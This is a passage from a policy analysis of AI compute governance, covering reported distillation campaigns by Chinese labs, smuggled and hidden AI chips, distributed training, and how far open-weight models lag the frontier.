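A developer can distill a rival's model without having its weights. It can open accounts with the rival's service, send the model millions of questions, and train its own model on the answers. American companies say that Chinese developers have done this on a large scale.

In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported distillation campaigns, according to Lawfare. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to prompt its Claude models over 16 million times. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* that Anthropic sent US senators a letter in June, saying Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when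 Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote about the letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* for the Chinese newspaper Global Times. They quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

The sharpest dispute was over Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, said that Moonshot had drawn on Anthropic's model Fable and had built an internal platform for distilling American models. The day before, Huang had denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited its performance to an original design. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied jokingly to Kratsios that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so training a new frontier model in 15 days would deserve a Guinness record. 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reported the exchange.

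Xia's argument counts against the idea that Moonshot built K3 mainly on Fable after Fable's release. It does not rule out distillation from earlier American models, or a late round of training on Fable's answers. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that outside researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for the accusation. Even Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked K3 on other grounds, accepted that distillation could not explain its performance. But OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation at the end of September, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). Ball and OpenAI could both be right if distillation helped Moonshot but does not account for most of K3's performance.

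On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made the most detailed official accusation. They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware. China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry also called the claims groundless, and said distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. It threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses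 US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). In July, Beijing had already accused American firms of training on Chinese examples.

The accusations call for caution because the accusers compete with the accused or want to restrict them. Still, several companies and agencies have described the same practice, some giving specific numbers of accounts, so large-scale querying probably took place. It is much less clear how much the querying improved the Chinese models, because the number of exchanges does not measure what a model learned from them.

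Distillation matters for hardware controls because it takes so little compute. Suppose each of the 29 million exchanges in Anthropic's complaint against Alibaba contained 1,000 tokens. Training a model with 32 billion active weights on all 29 billion tokens would take about 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP (6 × 32 billion × 29 billion), a little over half the reporting threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Sixteen H100s could finish the training in about four days. The developer needs a good model to start from, but can download one.

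Only the company that sells access can do much about this. It can check customers' identities, look for suspicious patterns, and hide the model's reasoning. Kratsios argues that distilled models may not keep up as detection improves. Lawfare doubted that the White House's plan would deter anyone. The American agencies describe developers who send their requests by several routes and share premium subscriptions. A company cannot hide its answers from customers who pay for them, and if the stronger model has public weights, developers can distill it without an account.

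### Does limiting compute also slow invention?

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a limit on compute could reduce the number of new methods. Barnett's catalogue of 36 improvements is the best attempt to measure how much compute this testing takes. For each improvement, he estimated the compute used to train every model reported in the original paper and added up the total. The Transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Hoffmann and colleagues' work on dividing compute between model size and text took about 10²³, and the most expensive entry, Meta's method of training a model to predict several tokens at once, took nearly 4 × 10²³. Nine improvements took a negligible amount. Most of those are faster ways to do the same mathematics, which researchers can check without training a whole model.

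Barnett's list also gives the number of improvements that would have survived a cap at each level:

| Cap on compute for all of a paper's experiments | Improvements still possible | Time to use that much on 16 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 14 of 36 (39%) | 1.8 hours |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 18 of 36 (50%) | 18 hours |
| 10²² FLOP | 24 of 36 (67%) | 7.3 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | 29 of 36 (81%) | about 10 weeks |
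| 10²⁴ FLOP | 36 of 36 (100%) | 2 years |

The draft treaty's compute limits are looser than these caps because they apply to each training run separately, and most papers report many runs. Those limits alone would therefore have let researchers do the work behind at least 24 of the improvements without telling anyone.

A cap on hardware gives a similar result. Most of the improvements known to have needed more than eight H100s are ways of spreading training over many chips. One of them took negligible compute in total, but its developers tested it on hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s. Someone with a hidden cluster of 16 chips would have little use for these methods.

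Excluding cases where it was negligible, the compute used to develop new methods grew 2.5× a year (95% interval 1.9× to 3.4×), and the speed of the hardware grew 2.1× a year. Computing power per dollar grew only about 1.3× a year, so cheaper chips explain just part of the increase. Seven of the eight improvements from 2024 took more than 6 × 10²² FLOP. If the trend continued to 2028, the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. But people with bigger clusters run bigger experiments, so the ideas may not have needed all the compute that researchers used.

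The catalogue also leaves out a lot of compute. Papers rarely report failed experiments, and later tests at larger scale are often published elsewhere or not at all. The catalogue also omits the secret methods of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and everything in post-training. Inventing these methods therefore took more compute than the catalogue shows. But researchers under a cap would run smaller experiments, abandon weak ideas sooner, and look for methods that suit small clusters.

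A cap should do the most to prevent discoveries that help only in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues think such discoveries account for most past progress. The correction by Hoffmann and colleagues is a good example, because researchers who could do only small runs might not have noticed that the earlier advice was wrong. Large tests also help to persuade people, because a company about to commit a large cluster for months wants evidence that a method works at that size. After OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²² FLOP on a method for training models to fill in missing text and published it, DeepSeek used 8.6 × 10²² FLOP to test it again.

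However, a method that helps only above the cap is useless to anyone who stays below it. If the earlier mistake does little harm in small runs, a small hidden cluster loses little by making it. A cap therefore mostly prevents inventions that would not help small clusters catch up. Preventing them would still help against a state that secretly builds a large cluster, because the state would have to use its own resources to find out which methods work at that scale. For small clusters, the evidence gives little reason to expect a cap to slow progress much. Barnett recommends combining caps with other measures, such as laws.

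### Could governments restrict the research itself?

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that to hold AI back for more than a few months, governments would need some restrictions on research, and therefore on the people who do it. This is conceivable because the core group of researchers at the leading companies is small, and a government that recruited many of them for a secret project would leave noticeable gaps in other teams.

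The draft treaty relies partly on interviews with researchers, which work only if interviewers can reach them. Some researchers might move to a country that refuses to take part. A government could refuse to let inspectors in because it has a classified programme or because it wants to protect other military secrets, and the rest of the world could not tell which. A research team is also harder to find than a data centre, because it needs only an office until it wants to run a large experiment.

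Forbidden research on efficiency would also be difficult to separate from permitted applied work. Google's researchers introduced the Transformer as a better way to translate between languages. One trick that speeds up DeepSeek-V3 goes back to a 2014 paper on simulating combustion. A censor reading either paper when it came out would have had no obvious reason to stop it. Universities and other academic groups produced seven of the 36 improvements in Barnett's catalogue, so rules that covered only company staff would miss a good part of the field.

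Restricting the spread of these methods would do considerable harm to science. The methods that make a dangerous model cheaper also make useful ones cheaper, including for hospitals and universities that cannot afford large clusters. Researchers would need permission to study ordinary questions about computing, and some would avoid whole subjects for fear of breaking the rules. The rules would also face legal challenges in countries that protect scientific publication as speech. They would be easiest to defend if they covered only a few kinds of experiment at a few companies, but then more methods would spread.

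### What changes when AI does the research?

Controls on researchers rest on the assumption that progress depends on a limited number of skilled people, which is becoming less true. In November 2026 OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed, without anyone stepping in, 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Better agents may not explain the whole rise, because researchers also changed which tasks they delegated.

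EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgment. In the sample of ideas they discussed, they credited people with those behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped to produce key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. The draft treaty's research restrictions are meant to prevent the discovery of better ways to do pretraining.

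METR also found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. This was not a controlled experiment, and research with vaguer goals may have sped up less.

AI agents can't be tracked through job changes or registered addresses, and interviewing one would be pointless because its owner can delete the conversation or start a fresh copy. A government that used agents would also need to recruit fewer people for a secret programme, so their disappearance would be easier to hide. At OpenAI, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. A hidden team of 20 that used agents as heavily would have 114 agent workdays a day, though these would not necessarily equal the work of 114 people, since much of the agents'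 output at OpenAI may have been poor.

The agents need chips, which gives inspectors something to look for. OpenAI valued the median researcher's use of the agents at $2,400 a day at customer prices. At $3 per hour, that would rent about 33 H100s around the clock, twice the number that the draft treaty would leave undeclared. The real number is likely to be lower, because the price includes a profit and OpenAI probably uses newer chips. It will also fall as models need less compute to run. For now, a group with one small cluster could not run many such agents and still have chips left for experiments. A state with a large data centre could do both, and the draft treaty would allow it to run existing models there. Inspectors would then have to tell AI research apart from other programming, which is one of the hardest parts of monitoring inference.

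### How did the attempt to contain cryptography fail?

Governments have tried before to keep a field of mathematics and computing from spreading. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at the British intelligence agency GCHQ invented public-key encryption, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ kept the work classified until 1997, and it did not leak. The secrecy made little difference, because American academics reinvented both main methods within four years and published them in 1976 and 1977.

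The United States tried to control the spread of encryption. In 1977 an NSA employee warned a professional society of engineers that publishing papers on encryption might break arms-export law. American rules treated strong encryption software as a munition into the 1990s. But in 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. Volunteers in Europe later rebuilt a newer version by scanning its source code from printed books, which were legal to export. The government gave up most of the controls in 2000.

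The controls did have some effect. During the 1990s American companies sold weaker encryption abroad than at home, which made foreign users easier to spy on. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weakened encryption and that attackers could exploit this.

Containment is less hopeless for AI training methods than it was for cryptography. Any home computer could run PGP, so users needed only the code. A better training method is of little use without chips, and a small cluster's hardware limits how much it gains from a leak. Once a strong encryption program was public, restricting later ones achieved little because the public one remained good enough. Training methods keep improving, so holding back next year's has some value even if this year's have leaked. American software companies lobbied against the encryption rules because they wanted to sell encryption abroad.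 AI companies would probably resist limits on their research, but they already have a commercial reason to hide their best methods. The United States also tried to contain encryption largely by itself, while the draft treaty would need China's cooperation from the start.

GCHQ's case is more discouraging than PGP's, because a few people with security clearances kept the secret perfectly and still gained only about four years. AI has far more researchers looking for new methods than cryptography had in the 1970s, and they now have agents to help them, so rediscovery might be faster. Even so, if governments could hold back every new training method by two years, each capability would come within reach of small clusters about two years later. But they would have to keep up the secrecy for as long as they wanted the delay, and it wouldn't affect methods that are already published.

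## What can the chips already in circulation do?

Tracking every new AI chip from the factory onwards would do nothing about the chips that companies, governments and smugglers already have. A group that hides enough of them could keep training models and use any better method that someone publishes or leaks.

### How many AI chips are there, and who owns them?

Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the H100's figure, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world had roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

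Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If the total stock of chips has grown at the same pace, it will reach around 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and chips less than a year old will make up 60% of it. Broadcom, which makes Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in a single quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

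Most of these chips are easy to find. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They keep it in enormous buildings, and the record size for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

The other 29% came to about 6 million H100-equivalents. The cloud company CoreWeave had around 850,000 of those and Elon Musk's xAI about 550,000. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the rest, but much of it belongs to dozens of smaller cloud companies, some building national projects in countries such as Canada, France and Singapore. Nvidia often sells through server makers and distributors, so its sales records may not show where a chip ended up.

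| Group | Rough size at the end of 2025 | Main obstacle to tracking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five largest owners | 14 million H100-equivalents | Few, apart from the companies' resistance |
| All other recorded buyers | 6 million | Many owners, and sales through middlemen |
| Smuggled into China (partly counted above) | 0.3 to 1.6 million | No honest records |
| Military sites | Unknown | Secrecy |
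| Gaming cards | Tens of millions of much slower cards | Private owners |

Public maps of data centres do not fill these gaps. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that its map of large sites covers only a minority of the world's AI compute. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the available figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds. A government could learn far more than outside researchers by ordering companies to report their chips, so most of the unmapped chips are not really hidden.

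Barnett expects that states may refuse to include military chips in a tracking scheme. El Capitan, a publicly known American supercomputer for nuclear weapons research in California, has more than 43,000 AMD processors, each about as fast as an H100 at 8-bit calculations. It does its main work on a classified network. Other states presumably have machines that they do not announce.

Gaming cards are numerous but badly suited to training large models. Nvidia's RTX 4090, from 2022, does about a sixth as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100 and has 24 gigabytes of memory. Fifty-four of them would have more memory in total than the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows in an undeclared cluster, but would be only as fast as nine H100s. RTX 4090s also lack the fast direct links that data-centre chips use to share work. They are more useful for running small models, which the treaty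 is not meant to prevent.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

The best evidence on untracked chips comes from smuggling into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

The estimate combines two calculations. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or missing. The researchers reduce this for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scale it up on the guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, that only about a quarter of smuggling is detected. This gives 530,000. The second calculation multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese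 grey market by the number of chips each one handles. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each handling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. This gives 700,000.

Two cases account for nearly 90% of the alleged total. In the larger, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to Chinese customers in 2024 and 2025. One of them co-founded the server maker Supermicro, according to the think tank FDD (2026). The indictment states that $510 million of servers reached China and implies that at least half of the total did. The evidence in the other case is weaker. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 may be in China, though some may be elsewhere. The research group C4ADS (2026) adds that Megaspeed's owners may have Chinese ties, and considers its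 own count of diverted chips almost certainly too low.

Trade statistics provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The think tank CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, which is close to Epoch AI's figure. But Epoch AI used part of CNAS's method, so the agreement adds little confidence.

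Smugglers have also deceived inspectors. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives describes a case in which smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines before an inspection. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reported that chips were also going to Russia.

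In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting the company's AI chips. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he said he now believes that smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. His testimony does not narrow the estimates, but there is now little dispute that the trade exists.

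Smuggled chips are missing from American records, but the Chinese government may know where many of them are. Selling them is legal inside China, and a cluster of thousands needs a building and a large power supply. If China joined a treaty, it could probably find most of them, but proving this to the United States would be hard. If China declared 300,000 smuggled chips, American officials could not tell from today's estimates whether that was all of them or another 1.3 million remained undeclared.

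### Do old chips wear out fast enough?

AI hardware generally lasts several years, according to Epoch AI, though the exact figures are controversial. Governments that control only new production would therefore have to wait years for the old stock to disappear. Companies' accounts are a poor guide to how long chips work. In 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, but that figure reflects when the company expects to replace a server, which may still work.

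Some of the best public data on chip failures come from Meta's training of Llama 3.1. In 54 days on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs interrupted the run 148 times and faults in their memory another 72 times. If each of these interruptions had meant a dead chip, Meta would have been losing about 9% of its chips a year. The rate of permanent loss was probably lower, because a restart or repair can bring a chip back. However, older chips may fail more often.

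A hidden cluster would also need maintenance. The American supercomputer Titan ran on 18,688 Nvidia GPUs for nearly seven years. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov et al., 2020) describes three rounds of repairs in that time, two to the GPUs' mechanical assembly and one to their circuit boards. The owner of a hidden cluster could not ask Nvidia for help with repairs on that scale, but could take parts from broken servers to keep others running. Most of the other components, such as fans and power supplies, would be easy to buy.

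If 9% of chips fail each year and none are replaced, a cluster of 10,000 would shrink to about 6,200 after five years and to half its original size after a little over seven. Training methods improve faster than this. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, it falls by a factor of 243 in five years, and the surviving 6,200 chips could then do what would have taken 1.5 million chips at the start. Even if research restrictions held the improvement to 1.5× a year, the cluster would become more capable every year despite the failures.

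Obsolescence does even less to limit the use of existing chips. Owners replace working chips because newer ones do more calculations for the same electricity. That efficiency matters to a company with competitors, but not to someone who wants one fixed capability. Software support also ends eventually. In 2025 Nvidia dropped the eight-year-old V100 from new versions of its main programming toolkit, but anyone can keep using an old version.

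Replacing chips may even make them harder to track, because a large company can sell its old ones to many small buyers. Such sales have been limited so far. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave retired about half of its 2022 chips during 2023, but expects it to retire no chips in 2026 because demand for older chips is still strong. When chips from the present boom are retired, millions could be resold. Governments could prevent much of the tracking problem by requiring large owners to destroy retired chips or sell them only to registered buyers.

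### What could a hidden cluster train?

The compute available for a training run is the number of chips × the speed of each chip × utilisation × time. Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that goes to useful work, and it is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. Meta reported utilisation of 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1, so 40% is a realistic figure for a competent team. At 40%, each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Scher and colleagues assume more than twice that speed, because they assume developers train at lower precision and with higher utilisation.

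For 16 chips running for a year, which is about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, the total is:

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP

Larger clusters need less time. The power figures below assume 1.47 kilowatts per H100, which Epoch AI derived from CoreWeave's accounts. This includes the rest of the server but not the cooling.

| Hidden chips | Time | Training compute | Power | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
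| 16 | 1 year | 2 × 10²³ FLOP | 24 kW | A fifth of the draft treaty's ban |
| 1,000 | 100 days | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.5 MW | About the same as DeepSeek-V3 |
| 10,000 | 100 days | 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 15 MW | Slightly less than Llama 3.1's largest model |
| 100,000 | 100 days | 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 147 MW | About 70% of Grok 4 |

Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, was the largest training run Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026. Companies have probably trained larger models since without publishing the figures. Five leading AI developers together used about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A hidden project with 10,000 chips therefore could not keep up with the frontier while other companies were free to advance it. Under a treaty that stopped the frontier from advancing, the project would not need to keep up, and it could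 go well past the legal limit.

To reach a more advanced capability, the project would still have to wait for methods to improve. If a capability initially needs 10²⁷ FLOP, a project training on 10,000 chips for 100 days would have to wait about 18 months if methods improve 10× a year, or three years if they improve 3×. With 16 chips training for a year, the wait would be 3.7 or 7.7 years. These figures assume that the project uses all its chips for one successful run. In practice, it would also need chips for experiments, which take up a large share of the compute at AI companies.

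The cluster of 1,000 chips is the most worrying entry in the table. It could exceed the treaty's ban in a month, and the drafters estimate that it would be harder to find than a site with 10,000. At the end of 2025, 1,000 chips made up 0.005% of the world's stock.

### Can many small sites train one model together?

A group could also avoid detection by spreading its chips over many small sites, but in ordinary training, chips have to exchange data constantly. In the simplest arrangement, each site has a full copy of the model and trains it on a different part of the text. After each batch, every site calculates adjustments to the weights, and the sites average them before continuing. For a model with 72 billion weights, a set of adjustments takes up 144 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and sending it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 19 minutes. A batch may take only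 seconds to process, so the chips would be idle nearly all the time.

Newer methods let the sites communicate much less often. In DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, each site trains alone for hundreds of steps. The sites then average the changes in their weights and start again from the result. With eight sites and 500 steps between exchanges, small models trained this way did as well as ones trained with constant communication. Rounding the changes before sending them reduces the data further. At four bits each, the 72 billion changes come to 36 gigabytes, which takes about five minutes to send over the same connection, a minor delay if the sites train for a few hours between exchanges.

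People have already trained fairly large models over the internet. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens. The run used up to 112 H100s on three continents and took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. The chips spent at least 83% of the time computing instead of waiting for data. Covenant-72B (2026), the product of one of the largest public runs of this kind, has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took roughly 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4, but nearly half of the treaty's limit for any training run.

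A site with 16 H100s would contribute about 5.5 × 10²² FLOP in 100 days. Eighteen such sites could therefore reach 10²⁴ FLOP if the distance between them did not reduce efficiency, and their chips would cost about $9 million at 2025 prices. Matching the hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would take 625 sites, which is far more difficult because the quality of training tends to fall when many sites work separately for long periods, and every extra site adds people who might talk. Distributed training therefore makes it much easier to break a low limit, but it is not yet a practical way to train a frontier model in secret.

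The draft treaty forbids this, since it counts chips that work on the same task as one cluster, but the rule is hard to enforce. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, but concedes that skilled adversaries might evade detection. Sending 36 gigabytes every few hours could easily be mistaken for a company's backups, and the sites could vary the timing or send the data slowly.

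### What would a memory limit change?

Methods like DiLoCo require every site to hold the whole model, so a limit on memory restricts the model's size. At the usual 16 bytes per weight for training, the draft treaty's limit allows about 80 billion weights, so Covenant-72B would only just fit. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, would need 10.7 terabytes, more than eight times the limit.

Developers could split a larger model's layers between sites. This brings back the communication problem, because each site has to pass its results to the next for every token. In a model with DeepSeek-V3's dimensions, the results for one token are 7,168 numbers, or about 14 kilobytes at two bytes each. Nine sites of 16 H100s could together process about 260,000 tokens per second, so each connection would carry roughly 30 gigabits per second in each direction. That is above the threshold of 25 gigabits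 per second at which the treaty treats separate groups of chips as one cluster. Compressing the results could bring the traffic below that threshold, but a steady flow would still be easier to notice than an occasional exchange.

Barnett thinks capping the memory of unmonitored clusters might be enough to counter distributed training. A limit of 320 gigabytes would restrict each site to about 20 billion weights. A group training across such sites could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP by training a model of that size on 8.3 trillion tokens, but the result would be worse than a larger model trained with the same compute. The group could also move part of the training state into ordinary server memory and accept slower training. A limit this low would also affect everyone else, because a single standard H100 server would exceed it. Every hospital or university with one would have to register it and allow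 inspections.

### Could governments find the existing chips?

The obvious first step is for governments to build a register of chip owners. They could require Nvidia, Google and the server makers to hand over their sales records, then check how many of those chips the buyers still have. If a few dozen companies cooperated, the register would quickly cover most of the world's compute. Barnett considers existing chips harder to track than new ones, partly because smuggled chips may leave no trail in financial or supply chain records, but he notes that the task is much easier because chips are now concentrated in large data centres.

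Accounting for the last few per cent of chips would be far harder. If the world has 50 million H100-equivalents and a register accounts for 99% of them, 500,000 are still missing, enough for 50 clusters of 10,000. To be sure that fewer than 10,000 were missing, governments would have to account for more than 99.98%. Most of the missing chips would probably be broken, lost or scattered among many owners, and would never form a cluster, but the register could not show which ones had been gathered into one.

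Nuclear accounting has had the same problem. In 1996 the US Department of Energy published an account of the roughly 111 tonnes of plutonium the country had produced or acquired over 50 years. The records and the stocks differed by 2.8 tonnes, enough for hundreds of bombs. The department attributed the difference mostly to measurement errors and material stuck in equipment, not theft. Chips are easier to account for because inspectors can count them and read their serial numbers. But companies have sold AI chips as ordinary goods, whereas the American government guarded its plutonium from the start.

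Location checks would help mainly with chips that are already registered. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had developed optional software that could show which country a chip is in, beginning with its Blackwell generation. If every registered chip had to report its location regularly, inspectors could investigate any that stopped. But the owner of an unregistered chip would not install the software. Pressure on transit countries is a cruder measure. In March 2025 the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025), but many chips had already passed through.

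Governments could also offer to buy chips. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, buying all 6 million H100-equivalents outside the five largest owners would have cost about $190 billion. That is less than a fifth of the world's yearly investment in AI, which Epoch AI puts at close to $1 trillion. Moving the chips to monitored data centres, while letting their owners use them remotely, would cost much less. Either offer should attract small cloud companies and universities that have nothing to hide. Smugglers would want more money, since their chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and a state that wants a secret cluster would refuse to sell.

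Power use is a better way to find those who refuse to cooperate, but it works only for large clusters. A cluster of 100,000 chips draws at least 147 megawatts and needs substations and cooling equipment that are visible in satellite images. Ten thousand chips draw about 15 megawatts, as much as some 12,000 American homes, but an existing factory could account for that demand. A thousand chips draw as much as a large office building.

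Bitcoin mining shows how badly a ban on computing can fail. China banned mining in 2021, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that reported mining there fell to zero that summer. By September it was back above a fifth of the world total. That implies more than two gigawatts of illegal computing, enough to power over a million H100s. The estimate is uncertain because miners can disguise their location, and local officials may have had reasons not to enforce the ban. A government that feared for its own security would search harder, and miners can spread out more easily than AI developers because they do not need fast connections between their machines.

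Military sites need a political solution. No state will let a rival's inspectors walk freely through a nuclear weapons laboratory, but a state could hide a large cluster in one. At the speed assumed above, a machine the size of El Capitan could do 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, 150 times the draft treaty's limit. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state cover sensitive equipment and negotiate which rooms inspectors enter, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show that it is complying. Similarly, a state could let inspectors measure a building's total power supply from outside, or move its military AI chips to a separate site where inspectors can count them without seeing the calculations. Neither measure would prove that the state had no other hidden site.

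The timing of a treaty also affects how many chips go missing. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban may stockpile chips beforehand, and public negotiations would give them plenty of notice. Requiring sellers to record the final owner of every chip would cost little today and not require a treaty. Each year without such records adds chips that inspectors would later have to find, about 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026 alone at current growth.

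## How far does access to strong models lag behind the frontier in practice?

The waiting times so far assume a treaty that no state has adopted. Researchers have also measured how long strong capabilities take to spread under today's much looser rules. They compare the best models with a class that is easier to get, such as open-weight models or models that fit on one gaming card. The capability lag is how long that class takes to reach a level the frontier has already reached. Most recent estimates are between four months and a year.

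### General ability

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. It compared them using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better.

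The scores are uncertain, so the researchers recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples, which is a generous standard. When they instead required its central score to be higher, the average lag grew to six months.

The gap averaged 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot published in April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). That puts it five to eight months behind.

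In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. Open-weight models were three months behind the frontier over nearly the same period, partly because many of the best ones in 2023 and 2024 were American, such as Meta's Llama models. Chinese companies now publish most of the leading open-weight models, so the two lags increasingly apply to the same models.

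American government testers at CAISI get similar results in their own tests. They judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, had about the same overall ability as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from six months earlier.

The measured gap depends heavily on the test. GLM-5.2 solved at least 95% of the problems in three public sets of advanced school mathematics, about as many as the best American models. These problems have become too easy to separate the leading models, and developers can tune a model to any public test. CAISI also has an unpublished programming test, in which a model rewrites a program in another language. GLM-5.2's programs passed 42% of the hidden checks, against 78% for GPT-5.5 and 80% for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic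 gave only to selected users. GLM-5.2 also did significantly worse on this test than Claude Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had claimed that its coding ability was between that of the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

### Hacking

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, down from a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested each model five times on each of 70 short tasks. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had models attack simulated networks, which takes many steps in a row. On a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven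 months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks.

By October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag at six to seven months. The estimate uses a hacking version of the ECI that Epoch AI built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The best open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The earlier estimate used different tests, so the lag may not have grown. But it could have, because closed models improved unusually fast in April. Epoch AI puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, and AISI warned in July that its figures could not predict whether open-weight models would match that jump.

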